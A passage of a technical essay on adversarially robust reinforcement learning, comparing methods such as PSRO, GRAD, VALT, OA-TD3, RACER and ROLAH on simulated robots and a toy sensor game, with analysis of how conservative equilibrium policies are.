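| Round | Agent's population | Adversary's population | Agent's equilibrium policy | Value of the small game | Policy to add |
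|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Follow | Pass on | Follow | 10 | Falsify |
| 2 | Follow | Pass on, falsify | Follow | 0 | Go against |
| 3 | Follow, go against | Pass on, falsify | Half of each | 5 | Detour |
| 4 | Follow, go against, detour | Pass on, falsify | Detour | 6 | None |

In round 3, the adversary falsifies half of the reports under its equilibrium mixture, so the agent's best response is to take the detour. In round 4, neither player can improve, so the algorithm stops at the equilibrium of the full game.

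In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2017), Marc Lanctot and colleagues extended this idea to large games with policy space response oracles (PSRO). PSRO replaces the exact best response in step 4 with a neural network trained by reinforcement learning and estimates the payoff matrix by simulating matches. If every new policy trains only against the opponent's latest policy, PSRO reduces to taking turns.

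Keeping the old policies takes more computation. In every round, the algorithm trains a new network for each player. With k policies on each side, the payoff matrix has k² entries, and adding one policy to each side requires another 2k + 1 sets of matches. With n players, the matrix has kⁿ entries. In the worst case, the algorithm must add every deterministic policy before it finds an equilibrium. It often stops much sooner, which is possible when a few policies cover the important threats.

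Researchers are still working on making PSRO more efficient. *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026) aims to reduce the experience that PSRO needs, and *Simulation-Free PSRO* (2026) aims to remove the need for simulated matches.

### GRAD and attacks that change gradually

*Game-Theoretic Robust RL Handles Temporally-Coupled Perturbations* (Liang, Sun and colleagues, 2023) treats robust reinforcement learning as a partially observable zero-sum game between an agent and an adversary. Its method, GRAD, applies PSRO to this game.

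They also change the threat model. An adversary limited only by a perturbation budget can push a reading as far as possible in one direction, then fully reverse it at the next step. Many real disturbances don't reverse so abruptly; a north-west wind, for example, will probably still be blowing from the north-west a moment later. Liang and colleagues argue that preparing for impossible reversals can make an agent too cautious.

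Let pₜ be the perturbation at step t, which is the difference between the false state and the true one. A temporally coupled adversary has to satisfy two constraints:

‖pₜ‖ ≤ ε and ‖pₜ₊₁ − pₜ‖ ≤ ε̄.

The first constraint is the usual budget, ε, on the size of the perturbation. The second limits how much the perturbation can change from one step to the next to ε̄, so it has no effect if ε̄ is 2ε or more. Liang and colleagues usually set ε̄ to one-fifth of ε, so an adversary that has raised a reading by ε needs ten steps to switch to lowering it by ε. They apply the same two constraints to an adversary that alters the agent's actions.

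In the partially observable stochastic game (POSG), the state includes the latest perturbation, because it determines what the adversary can do next. The agent does not see this perturbation or know which adversary from the population it is facing. When the adversary falsifies observations, the agent also cannot see the true state. Both the agent and the adversary use recurrent networks.

Each round of GRAD follows the steps of PSRO. A new agent trains against adversaries drawn at random from the adversary's equilibrium mixture, and a new adversary trains against agents drawn from the agent's mixture. Simulated matches then fill in the new entries of the payoff matrix. GRAD ends with a mixture of agent policies rather than a single network.

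### What the convergence proof covers

Liang and colleagues prove that GRAD reaches an approximate equilibrium if the game has a fixed number of steps and a finite number of actions.

The first part shows that the stopping rule is sound. Suppose each newly trained policy comes within δ/4 of a true best response, and training stops when the measured gap between what the two new policies achieve is below δ/2. The two training errors add at most δ/2 to that gap, so the true gap is below δ, and neither player could gain more than δ by switching policy.

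The second part shows that training must eventually stop. The current mixture is an equilibrium over the population, so any policy that improves on it must be new to the population. Each unfinished round therefore adds at least one new policy, and there are only finitely many deterministic policies to add.

The second part requires finitely many possible actions, observations and adversary perturbations. Finitely many actions are not enough, because an agent with continuous readings could respond differently to each of infinitely many observations. The first part assumes that each round of reinforcement learning comes close to a best response, which nobody can normally check for a neural network.

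The experiments meet only one of these finiteness conditions, the fixed number of steps, because the simulated robots have continuous readings and movements. The proof explains why GRAD is a sensible procedure, but only the experiments can show whether it works on these robots.

### How GRAD performed

Liang and colleagues tested GRAD on five simulated bodies: the four from the ATLA experiments and Humanoid, which is more complex and has arms and legs. They trained ten versions of each type of agent and reported the one with median robustness. They trained new adversaries from scratch to attack each agent.

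GRAD's average reward was 45% higher than that of the strongest alternative when temporally coupled adversaries falsified observations. On Humanoid, GRAD led by 17% when ordinary adversaries altered the agent's actions and by 40% when temporally coupled ones did. It also led by more than 20% on Humanoid when an ordinary adversary could alter both observations and actions.

Another test based the coupling on the average perturbation over the previous ten steps. The alternatives were PA-ATLA, a version of ATLA with a more efficient adversary, and WocaR, a 2022 method that estimates worst-case returns without training an adversary.

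| Simulated body | PA-ATLA | WocaR | GRAD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 2334 | 2256 | 2869 |
| Walker2d | 2137 | 2619 | 3134 |
| HalfCheetah | 3669 | 4228 | 4439 |
| Ant | 2689 | 3229 | 3617 |
| Humanoid | 1573 | 2017 | 2736 |

GRAD outperformed the better alternative by 36% on Humanoid but by only 5% on HalfCheetah, where the spread between episodes was larger than that lead.

Liang and colleagues included an alternating method trained with temporally coupled attacks, which separates the effect of keeping a population from that of the new threat model. But GRAD also trained for longer, so some of its advantage may come from the extra training. GRAD had 10 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah and 20 million on Ant and Humanoid, while the ATLA agents had 2 million or 10 million, depending on the difficulty of the task.

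GRAD's natural return was comparable to the other methods'. But most of those methods also train for robustness, so the comparison doesn't show how much reward GRAD loses relative to an agent trained without an adversary.

Training with GRAD took about 20 hours on a single V100 graphics processor for the three simpler bodies and about 40 hours for Ant and Humanoid. Many laboratories could run training of this length, and exact solvers are far from being able to solve these games. But unlike an exact solver, GRAD gives no bound on how far its policy is from an equilibrium.

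### What a learned attacker can miss

All these experiments estimate an agent's worst-case return by training an attacker against it. If the attacker learns the policy ν̂, then

J(π, ν̂) ≥ min over ν in N of J(π, ν).

The left side is what the test measures, and the right side is the agent's true worst-case return. The test can therefore overstate the agent's robustness but not understate it, except through random error from averaging a limited number of episodes.

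The error can be very large. Nakanishi and colleagues attacked the same agents with adversaries trained by two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, with the same perturbation budget. These are the lowest average rewards for two Walker2d agents:

| Agent | Attackers trained with PPO | Attackers trained with SAC |
|---|---|---|
| Smoothness penalty only | 3967 | 281 |
| ATLA | 3284 | 2359 |

A tester who used only PPO would have concluded that the first agent was more robust than the second, when it was far more vulnerable. Simpler attacks would not have revealed this either, since none of them lowered the first agent's average below 4000.

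GRAD's experiments contain another sign of missed attacks. Liang and colleagues attacked a WocaR agent with temporally coupled adversaries and varied ε̄, the limit on how quickly the perturbation could change. The attack worked well at 0.02 but did less damage as they raised the limit. A perfect attacker would do at least as much damage with a higher limit, because it could still use every attack that the lower limit allowed. The attackers with higher limits must therefore have missed some stronger attacks. Liang and colleagues suggest that a tighter limit helps the attacker by narrowing its search.

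If the adversary in GRAD fails to find a strong attack during training, that attack never enters the population and the agent never learns to defend against it. The measured gap at the end of training may then be small even though the agent is easy to exploit.

Testers can reduce the problem by using several learning algorithms and many training runs, then reporting the lowest result, as both Zhang et al. and Nakanishi et al. do. Each new attacker can bring the estimate closer to the true worst case, but testing more attackers cannot prove that no stronger one exists.

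Learned attackers are not always the strongest. In Nakanishi and colleagues' tests, one HalfCheetah agent averaged at least 2052 against every learned attacker but only 1823 against an attack with no training of its own. That attack searched for the false reading that would lead to the worst action according to the agent's own estimates of future reward.

### Training without a separate adversary

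Nakanishi and colleagues use those same estimates to avoid training an adversary at all. Their method, virtual alternative training (VALT), builds on SAC, which is off-policy: it stores past experience and reuses it many times. PPO is on-policy, so it learns from recent experience and then discards it, and therefore needs much more simulation.

Off-policy learning is hard to combine with a separately trained adversary. The adversary learns from how the agent reacts, but the agent keeps changing, so stored records of its reactions quickly go out of date. Alternating methods also need about twice as many simulator steps, because each player collects its own experience.

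VALT relies on the game being zero-sum. SAC already learns a function Q(s, a), which estimates the agent's future reward after action a in true state s. If the adversary shows the agent ŝ, the agent chooses its action from π(a | ŝ), so its expected future reward is

V(s, ŝ) = Σₐ π(a | ŝ) Q(s, a).

For continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum, and SAC adds a small bonus for randomness. The adversary's value for showing ŝ is the negative of V(s, ŝ), so the adversary doesn't need a separate value function as long as Q includes the effect of its interference at later steps. Nakanishi and colleagues prove this relationship between the agent's and the adversary's values for a fixed agent policy.

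In one version, VALT-SOFT, the adversary favours harmful observations but does not always choose the worst one. It shows ŝ with a probability proportional to

p(ŝ | s) × exp(−V(s, ŝ)/α),

where p spreads probability evenly over the false states within the budget and α controls how aggressive the adversary is. Suppose an agent in the sensor game always follows the report, so that a true report is worth 10 and a false one 0. With α = 10, the adversary falsifies about 73% of reports. With α = 2, it falsifies over 99%, and with α = 100, it falsifies about 52%, which is close to random noise. The other version, VALT-EPS, shows the worst false state it can find with a fixed probability and otherwise picks one at random.

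The table gives the number of simulator steps in millions, followed by the lowest average reward across all attacks. "SAC and PPO" is a method that Nakanishi and colleagues built for comparison. It alternates between training the agent with SAC and training the adversary with PPO.

| Simulated body | ATLA | SAC and PPO | SAC with smoothness penalty | VALT-EPS | VALT-SOFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
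| HalfCheetah | 10; 3504 | 6; 1823 | 1; 2026 | 1; 4647 | 1; 3584 |
| Hopper | 10; 1806 | 5.5; 3198 | 0.5; 2947 | 0.5; 3212 | 0.5; 2986 |
| Walker2d | 10; 2359 | 6.5; 1343 | 1.5; 5180 | 1.5; 3442 | 1.5; 4981 |
| Ant | 20; 2408 | 13; −354 | 3; 68 | 3; 1487 | 3; 2757 |

VALT used between one-seventh and one-twentieth as many steps as ATLA, but part of that reduction comes from SAC itself. Comparing VALT with the alternating SAC method isolates the effect of removing the trained adversary. In that comparison, VALT used about one-quarter to one-eleventh as many steps.

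VALT reduces the amount of simulated experience needed, but not necessarily the computing time, because it has to calculate harmful observations during training. Nakanishi and colleagues note that robust methods, including theirs, need more computation than ordinary reinforcement learning. Needing less experience matters most when it is slow or expensive to collect.

VALT was also not the most robust method for every simulated robot. On Walker2d, SAC with only a smoothness penalty had a higher worst score than either version of VALT. On Ant, PPO with a smoothness penalty scored 3196 and VALT-SOFT scored 2757, although PPO used 10 million steps and VALT-SOFT used 3 million.

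When VALT-SOFT collected only adversarial observations in Ant, the agent became so pessimistic that learning broke down. Nakanishi and colleagues found that collecting about half of the experience with true observations generally worked well.

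## Why equilibrium policies give up reward when nobody attacks

When Nakanishi and colleagues trained an Ant agent only on falsified observations, it performed badly because it had failed to learn. An equilibrium policy can also earn little without an attacker, but because it accepts a lower reward in exchange for protection. Critics who call equilibrium policies too conservative are objecting to this tradeoff. Experiments often measure both kinds of loss together, so the complaint needs a precise definition.

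### Measuring conservatism

Let ν₀ be the adversary policy that does nothing, so that J(π, ν₀) is the natural return of π. Then

conservatism(π) = max over π′ of J(π′, ν₀) − J(π, ν₀).

In the sensor game, ν₀ passes on every report, so the equilibrium policy, the detour, has a conservatism of 10 − 6 = 4.

| The agent's policy | Natural return | Conservatism | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow | 10 | 0 | 6 |
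| Follow or detour with equal probability | 8 | 2 | 3 |
| Always detour | 6 | 4 | 0 |
| Choose a side by tossing a coin | 5 | 5 | 1 |
| Always go against the report | 0 | 10 | 6 |

Conservatism and exploitability measure losses against different opponents, and a policy can score badly on both. For example, an agent that always goes against the report gives up all its natural return without gaining any protection.

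Conservatism also differs from risk aversion, which is a dislike of variable outcomes and can occur without an adversary. With the faulty sensor, which gives false reports 15% of the time, following the reports earns more on average than taking the detour but earns nothing in the worst tenth of runs. An agent that gives those runs enough weight will take the detour even though nobody is attacking and it has the exact error rate.

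Undertraining is harder to separate out. For a simulated robot, nobody knows the best possible natural return, so researchers compare a robust agent with one that they trained without an adversary. Write J₀(π) for the natural return of π, and B for the best natural return of any policy. Let π* be the exact equilibrium policy, π_r the robust policy that training produced, and π_b the ordinary policy. The measured gap is then

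J₀(π_b) − J₀(π_r) = [B − J₀(π*)] + [J₀(π*) − J₀(π_r)] − [B − J₀(π_b)].

Only B − J₀(π*) is reward lost to the equilibrium's caution. The middle term comes from errors in robust training, and the last from errors in ordinary training. If ordinary training falls far enough short of B, the measured gap is negative, as it was when RARL earned more reward than ordinary training in tests without an adversary.

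### When the equilibrium policy costs nothing

If the adversary in the sensor game can falsify at most 30% of reports, the equilibrium policy is to follow every report, with a guarantee of 7. Following every report is also the best policy without an adversary, so the equilibrium policy's conservatism is 0. Equilibrium play is therefore not inherently conservative.

The table shows how the solution changes with the largest share of reports that the adversary can falsify.

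| Largest f | Guarantee from following | Equilibrium policy | Value of the game | Conservatism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 9 | Follow | 9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 7 | Follow | 7 | 0 |
| 0.39 | 6.1 | Follow | 6.1 | 0 |
| 0.41 | 5.9 | Detour | 6 | 4 |
| 1 | 0 | Detour | 6 | 4 |

The game's value falls gradually as the limit rises, but conservatism jumps from 0 to 4 as the limit passes 0.4. With a limit of 0.41, the agent gives up 4 in natural return to raise its guarantee by only 0.1. With a limit of 1, giving up the same amount raises the guarantee by 6. A designer who looks only at the game's value would see almost no difference between limits of 0.39 and 0.41.

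At a limit of exactly 0.4, following and taking the detour both guarantee a return of 6, so both are maximin policies and a solver might output either. A designer should always check for such ties, because choosing the policy with the higher natural return doesn't lower the guarantee.

### The complaint, premise by premise

The case against deploying an equilibrium policy needs all of these premises:

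1. The policy with the best natural return has a lower worst-case return than the equilibrium policy, so the agent has to trade one for the other.
2. The agent usually meets no attacker, or one much less damaging than the worst the threat model allows.
3. The agent cannot recognise this and change its behaviour.
4. The reward it loses matters more than the protection it gains.

In the sensor game with a limit of 0.3, a policy can be robust without giving up reward when nobody attacks, so the complaint that it is too cautious fails. Where a policy must give up reward, whether the trade is worthwhile depends on the deployment. Losing 4 when nobody attacks to gain 0.1 under attack is hard to defend, but losing 4 to gain 6 may be sensible if attacks are common or a crash would be very expensive.

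Several different modelling choices can make the premises true, and training can produce a similar loss when none of them is at fault.

| Cause of the lost reward | Example in the sensor game |
|---|---|
| The modelled adversary can do more than any real one | Real attackers can falsify at most 30% of reports, but the model allows 100% |
| The model assumes that an adversary is always present | An attacker could falsify every report, but most runs have no attacker |
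| The model assumes that the adversary optimises perfectly | The real attacker falsifies 10% of reports at random |
| The policy never adapts | The agent learns after each run whether the report was true, but ignores its record |
| Training fails | The agent's network never learns which side a report indicates |

Training against an attacker stronger than any real one can reduce the reward a policy guarantees under attack, as well as the reward it earns when nobody attacks. If real attackers can falsify only 30% of reports, the detour guarantees a reward of 6 against them, but following the reports would guarantee 7.

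The failure to adapt can follow directly from the maximin objective. Suppose the agent plays the sensor game many times and learns the truth after each round. Even after 99 true reports, an exact maximin policy takes the detour. An adversary that falsifies half of all reports could have produced that record by chance, and against this adversary, following the report earns 5 while the detour earns 6. An agent could start following reports after 99 true ones and return to the detour permanently after the first false one. This would lower its guaranteed reward over the whole series by at most 6, but an exact maximin policy must have the highest possible guarantee.

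### Natural and attacked returns in simulated robots

*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization* (Nie, Fu and colleagues, 2025) compares robust agents with agents trained without an adversary. The adversary alters actions, so if the agent chooses a, the robot carries out a + δ, where no component of δ exceeds ε in size.

Their method, OA-TD3, does not train a separate adversary. It learns a second value function, Q_adv, which assumes the worst alteration at every later step. For an agent that chooses its action by a fixed rule μ, this function satisfies

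Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ × the average over next states s′ of min over δ of Q_adv(s′, μ(s′) + δ).

The agent then learns to maximise

ω Q(s, a) + (1 − ω) × min over δ of Q_adv(s, a + δ),

where Q is the ordinary value function and ω sets the weight on natural return. With ω = 0, this is the maximin objective, and Nie and colleagues prove that an idealised version of the method converges to the best worst-case policy. In the experiments, they set ω between 0.4 and 0.6. The agents therefore aim for a compromise and do not have the guarantee of a maximin policy.

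The table compares OA-TD3 with TD3, the ordinary learning algorithm it is based on. The middle column covers two older methods that train the agent alongside an adversary, which Chen Tessler and colleagues introduced in 2019. Nie and colleagues report the better of these two methods' scores in each test. Each entry gives the natural return, then the return under the strongest attack.

| Simulated body | TD3 | Older adversarial methods | OA-TD3 |
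|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 5548; 719 | 705; 56 | 6228; 2853 |
| Walker2d | 3953; 740 | 2616; 1070 | 4725; 1172 |
| Hopper | 3155; 621 | 2865; 806 | 3618; 914 |
| HalfCheetah | 9745; 2941 | 1461; 676 | 12088; 3228 |

The older methods lost 87% of TD3's natural return on Ant and 85% on HalfCheetah, but their returns under attack suggest a cause other than caution. A maximin policy should do at least as well as TD3 under the worst attack, yet these agents did worse. Either their training failed, or they had prepared for the wrong threat. The older methods let the adversary replace the agent's action some of the time, or blend its own action with the agent's, instead of adding a small alteration at every step.

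Walker2d and Hopper look more like a real trade-off. On Walker2d, the older methods lost 1,337 in natural return and gained 330 under attack. On Hopper, they lost 290 and gained 185.

OA-TD3 earned between 12% and 24% more than TD3 without an attacker, so the results showed no loss of reward from robust training. But the comparison favours OA-TD3 in two ways. Nie and colleagues tuned ω and ε for each task but ran the older methods with their published settings. OA-TD3 also took almost three times as long as TD3 to train for the same number of steps, about 5.4 hours against 1.9 on Walker2d. It matched TD3's natural return after about half as many steps, but this still took 2.7 hours, so a longer TD3 run might have narrowed the gap.

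The advantage was smaller when Nie and colleagues applied the same idea to PPO. Natural returns rose by 6% to 9% on Ant, Walker2d and Hopper, which is about the size of the standard errors. Returns under the strongest attack rose more, for example from 1473 to 2575 on Hopper.

A simple maze task shows the caution that results when training works. The agent controls the forces on a ball that has to reach a goal. The TD3 agent steers the ball close to the walls, while the OA-TD3 agent keeps it farther away so that a small push will not cause a collision. If nobody pushes the ball, the extra distance brings no benefit.

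Natural returns are easier to measure than attacked returns because they don't require a search for an attacker. Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *Robust Policy Optimization via Adversarial Importance Sampling*, show that the attacker settings that do the most damage to one agent may not be the most damaging for another, so testing only a few can make agents look too robust. They tested between 6 and 14 times as many attacker configurations as earlier work. A comparison with few attackers may therefore measure fairly well how much natural return a robust policy gives up, but overstate how well the policy withstands attacks.

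### Training problems that look like caution

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Risk Sensitivity and Critic Consistency Regularization*, attribute part of the lost reward to the adversary disrupting training. A strong adversary keeps knocking a simulated walker over, so the agent spends its time in positions it cannot recover from and gets little practice at walking well. Its return without an attack therefore suffers, even if a good robust policy exists.

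Their method, RACER, penalises the adversary when the agent is already in danger. The adversary's reward is

−(r + R(s)),

where r is the agent's reward and R(s) measures the risk in state s. For the walker, part of R(s) is the amount by which its torso has dropped below a height of 1.2. The adversary can still push a stable walker hard, but it has less reason to keep attacking one that is about to fall.

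RACER also deals with an unintended source of pessimism. SAC, the underlying algorithm, trains two value estimates and uses the lower one to avoid overestimating value. If one estimate is 5 too high and the other 5 too low, the agent learns from the low one. Adversarial training makes the two estimates differ more, which increases this error, so RACER adds a penalty on the difference to keep them closer.

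For the final test, Wu and colleagues froze each agent and trained a new adversary against it. The SAC agent had no adversary, so its figures are natural returns, while the other agents' figures are returns under attack.

| Task | SAC, no attack | RARL, attacked | RACER, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker-Run | 261 | 258 | 300 |
| Hopper-Stand | 119 | 153 | 190 |
| Cheetah-Run | 275 | 268 | 310 |
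| Cartpole-Balance | 498 | 498 | 499 |

RACER's returns under attack are at least as high as SAC's natural returns on every task. If the new adversary did any harm, RACER's natural returns must be even higher, so robustness probably didn't lower them below SAC's. But the same reasoning applies to RARL, which came within 3% of SAC's natural return or exceeded it on every task. The table therefore gives little evidence of the over-caution that RACER is supposed to correct.

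The evidence is also noisy. Wu and colleagues trained five agents per method, and RACER's return on Hopper-Stand had a mean of 190 and a standard deviation of 191. They report no separate natural returns for the robust agents in this test. Across robots with altered mass and friction, one setting of the penalty for disagreement raised the average return on Walker-Run from 214 to 264, but a setting ten times larger lowered it to 205.

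RACER's softer adversary no longer minimises the agent's return, so even perfect training would not necessarily produce a maximin policy. The agent gets the least practice against attacks that come when the robot is already unstable, although a real attacker might do the most damage then.

The natural and worst-case objectives can also conflict during training, when a change to the network that improves one worsens the other. OA-TD3 removes the conflicting part of each change. Without this step, both natural and attacked returns fell on all four bodies, with the natural return on HalfCheetah dropping from 12,088 to 10,458.

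A designer also can't avoid the problem by leaving the adversary out of the agent's experience. Nakanishi and colleagues found that agents collecting only true observations did well without an attack but much worse under a strong one.

### Averaging over the worst adversaries

If the threat model allows attacks that could not really happen, the most direct remedy is to exclude them. *Robust Reinforcement Learning through Efficient Adversarial Herding* (Dong, Hsu and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a helicopter controller whose adversary can change the physical parameters to impossible values. The controller then performs worse in real conditions because it has to prepare for impossible ones.

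Choosing the attack strength for training takes care. *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning* reports that agents trained at one strength did well at that strength, but their robustness transferred poorly to much weaker or stronger attacks. Varying the strength at random during training made agents robust to a wider range. Nie and colleagues had a better result with a fixed limit. Their Walker2d agent, trained with ε = 0.2, outperformed TD3 at every attack strength from 0.1 to 0.4. Training with a smaller ε helped more against weak attacks, and with a larger ε against strong ones.

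Dong and colleagues propose ROLAH, a method for designers who do not know which attacks are realistic. It trains a "herd" of m adversaries, and the agent maximises its average return against the k most damaging. Averaging keeps a single extreme attack from dominating the agent's training.

Suppose the herd in the sensor game has four fixed adversaries, which falsify 100%, 10%, 5% and 0% of reports. Following the reports earns 0, 9, 9.5 and 10 against them, respectively. With k = 1, the agent prepares for the first adversary and takes the detour, which earns 6. With k = 3, following averages about 6.2 against the worst three, so the agent follows. Its natural return rises from 6 to 10, but its worst-case return falls from 6 to 0.

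In ROLAH, however, the adversaries learn, which undermines the argument for the new objective. Each adversary can choose any attack in the threat model, so if all of them find the most damaging one, the average over the worst k adversaries equals the worst-case return. An exact solution would therefore be as cautious as the ordinary maximin policy. ROLAH can be less cautious only if its adversaries converge to different attacks, for example because training leaves some of them with weaker ones. The agent then has no guarantee against the worst attack, and the designer has not chosen how much protection to give up.

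Dong and colleagues also argue that a herd of adversaries helps to find the worst attack. They prove that a large enough herd of different adversaries can approximate that attack to within any chosen error. But the theorem gives only the minimum size of such a herd, so it does not show that a small one is enough.

The next table gives normalised returns from tests of ROLAH on three simulated bodies with ten random seeds. Each entry lists the natural return, then the return against a newly trained adversary. The population method trains against all its adversaries equally instead of concentrating on the worst.

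| Simulated body | No adversary in training | RARL | Population average | ROLAH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 0.78; 0.42 | 0.79; 0.54 | 0.84; 0.70 | 0.95; 0.84 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.77; 0.16 | 0.72; 0.19 | 0.76; 0.24 | 0.87; 0.52 |
| Walker2d | 0.85; 0.36 | 0.84; 0.34 | 0.43; 0.34 | 0.84; 0.68 |

Training against a single adversary lowered RARL's natural return by at most 0.05, so the herd had little conservatism to remove. The clearest loss was on Walker2d, where the population method got about half the return of the agent trained without an adversary and was no better protected. That method averages over every adversary, so focusing too much on the worst case cannot explain the loss.

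ROLAH had the highest return under attack on all three bodies. When nobody attacked, it also earned more than ordinary training on Hopper and HalfCheetah, which suggests it improved learning in general. Some of the advantage may come from extra experience, because ROLAH collects a batch of episodes against each of the k adversaries for each agent update.

### Keeping the task solvable

An adversary may be able to make a task impossible. Suppose the adversary in the sensor game could also close the road, so that every choice earns 0. A zero-sum adversary would always close it. Every policy would then have a worst-case return of 0, so every policy would be maximin. The agent would have no reason to learn anything, and its natural return could be anywhere from 0 to 10.

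Huang, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game via Adaptively-Regularized Adversarial Training*, change the adversary's goal to prevent this. The agent commits to π, and the adversary then chooses ν to maximise

−α J(π, ν) + (1 − α) V*(ν),

where V*(ν) is the most that any policy could earn against ν. The method estimates V* by training a separate agent against the current adversary. With α = 1, this is the ordinary zero-sum game. With α = 0.5, the adversary maximises the agent's regret, the gap between V*(ν) and J(π, ν). The game is general-sum, because one player's gain is no longer exactly the other's loss.

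With α = 0.5, the adversary gains nothing by closing the road, since V* and J are both 0. If it leaves the road open, it can always cause a regret of at least 4 by choosing between true and false reports. The adversary therefore leaves the road open, and the agent can learn to take the detour.

Under the new objective, the agent still loses the original 4 units of reward by taking the detour. An agent that knows the reports are always false can use them as well as true ones, so V* is 10 in both cases. The adversary still chooses whichever case hurts the agent more, and the detour is still the agent's best choice. The method removes impossible tasks from training, but it doesn't remove attacks that the agent could easily beat if it knew about them.

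Huang and colleagues tested it on a car that has to merge onto a highway while the adversary controls how aggressively another car drives. The zero-sum adversary learned to block the main lane. Within about 20 training iterations, the agent's return without an adversary fell to the lowest possible level and stayed there. With α = 0.5, the agent learned to merge and then move quickly to the far lane. This test changed both the adversary's goal and the learning algorithm, so it does not show how much each contributed.

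A second test isolates the effect of α. The agent lands a simulated spacecraft while the adversary delays its commands by up to ten steps. Huang and colleagues found that agents trained with α = 0 were fragile, and those trained with 0.6 or 1 were overly conservative. Agents trained with 0.4 or 0.5 did best across the tested delays, which included no delay.

Training against an adversary that maximises regret gives up the maximin guarantee. For example, the best possible policy might get a return of 3 under some attack while the agent gets 1. The regret is only 2, so the adversary may choose a different attack with higher regret, even though the agent could have tripled its return by preparing for this one. The learning algorithm is also only guaranteed to converge locally, so it may settle on a solution that is worse than others further away.

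### Opponents that make mistakes

A maximin policy prepares for an opponent that never makes a mistake. *Strategically Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (Gonzales, Horwitz and colleagues, 2026) instead studies a risk-sensitive quantal response equilibrium, in which players make errors and dislike risk. In a quantal response, a player chooses better actions more often than worse ones but gives every action some probability.

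All players see the state in their setting, so it is not a POSG. The game is also general-sum, and the experiments use cooperative tasks. The results therefore concern unreliable partners, not attackers who interfere with hidden information.

One task is based on the stag hunt, a game in which two players each choose to hunt a stag or a hare. Hunting the hare always gives a reward of 2. Hunting the stag gives a reward of 4 if the partner does the same and 0 otherwise. A maximin player always hunts the hare because its worst-case reward is higher, so it gives up an extra 2 whenever the partner would have hunted the stag.

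A risk-sensitive player can strike a balance. One standard measure values an uncertain payoff u at

C = −(1/τ) log E[exp(−τu)],

where E is the expected value and a larger τ means more risk aversion. Suppose the partner hunts the stag with probability 0.8, so that hunting the stag pays 3.2 on average. With τ = 0.1, C is about 3.06, and the player prefers the stag. With τ = 1, it is about 1.54, and the player prefers the hare.

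In the experiment, two agents moved around a grid and played the stag hunt when they met. The least risk-averse pairs earned a combined return of nearly 60, and the most risk-averse pairs about 20. When a partner sometimes took a fixed action instead of following its policy, the risk-averse agents kept most of their return, while the others lost much of theirs. Caution reduced the natural return by about two-thirds here because the safe choice and the rewarding choice were different.

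Caution reduced reward far less in Overcooked, a game in which two agents prepare and deliver soup. Agents with different levels of risk aversion earned similar returns with their training partners.

This measure also comes with a weaker guarantee than a maximin policy. If the player expects the partner to behave according to p₀ but the partner actually follows p, the player's average payoff is at least

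C − D(p, p₀)/τ,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far p is from p₀. The guarantee is useful if the partner behaves roughly as expected, but it can become worthless if the partner does something very different. An attacker would have every reason to do so.

With equilibria of this kind, a small error in the estimated payoffs also changes the policy only slightly, as Gonzales and colleagues prove under their assumptions. An exact equilibrium policy can change completely, as it does in the sensor game when the limit on falsified reports passes 0.4. With a limit of 0.41, an agent that followed the sensor's report half the time and took the detour otherwise would earn 8 when nobody attacked, which is 2 more than if it always took the detour. Its guarantee would be 5.95, only 0.05 less.

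Allowing the adversary to make mistakes does not by itself make the agent less cautious. Suppose the adversary in the original sensor game gives a quantal response, and the agent follows reports more often than it goes against them. Falsifying is then the adversary's better action, so it falsifies more than half the reports. Following them earns less than 5, and the detour is still the agent's best choice. Even an adversary that chose completely at random would falsify half the reports, which is far more damaging than having no adversary.

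## Policies that allow for the adversary being absent

A designer who thinks attacks are uncommon can build that into the game. Let q be the probability that an attacker is present. The agent does not know at the start whether it faces one, and it maximises

(1 − q) J(π, ν₀) + q × min over ν in N of J(π, ν),

where ν₀ is again the adversary policy that does nothing. With q = 1 this is the maximin objective, and with q = 0 it is ordinary reinforcement learning. The weight ω on natural return in OA-TD3 plays a similar part, and a designer could read it as the probability that nobody attacks.

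The result is a Bayesian game, a model that John Harsanyi introduced in 1967 for players who lack information about one another. Each player has a type, which determines its goals or abilities, and a prior gives the probability of each combination of types before play begins. Here the second player has two possible types, "absent" and "present". The type can be included in the hidden state, so the game is still a POSG, and the agent can learn about the type only from its observations.

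### The sensor game with a possible attacker

If an attacker is present with probability q and, when present, falsifies reports with probability f, a share qf of all reports is false. By choosing f, the attacker can make this share anything from 0 to q. A single round is therefore the same as the sensor game in which at most a share q of reports can be falsified, and the threshold is again 0.4. If q is below 0.4, the agent should follow the report, and the value is 10(1 − q). Otherwise it should take the detour, and the value is 6.

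This guarantee is weaker than the maximin one because it holds only on average. With q = 0.1, following has a value of 9, averaged over runs with and without an attacker. The agent may earn 0 in the attacked runs, while the detour earns 6 in every run.

### Two rounds against the same type

Suppose the agent plays two rounds with q = 0.5, and the attacker is either present in both or absent from both. The agent learns whether a report was true only by acting on it. At this prior, the detour is better in a single round, and the agent earns 12 by taking it twice. The agent can instead follow the first report, then follow the second if the first was true and otherwise take the detour.

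| What the agent faces | Round 1 | Round 2 | Total | Two detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attacker | 10 | 10 | 20 | 12 |
| An attacker who strikes in round 1 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| An attacker who is honest in round 1 and strikes in round 2 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 12 |

The policy averages ½ × 20 + ½ × 6 = 13 against an attacker who strikes at once, and ½ × 20 + ½ × 10 = 15 against one who waits. Waiting does less damage because the honest first report earns the agent 10. The policy therefore guarantees an average of 13, and it earns 20 when nobody attacks. No policy can guarantee more than 13, because an attacker can keep every policy's average at or below that by always falsifying the first report and falsifying the second with probability 0.6.

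What should the agent believe after one true report? If an attacker falsifies the first report with probability f₁, Bayes' rule gives

q′ = q(1 − f₁)/(1 − q f₁).

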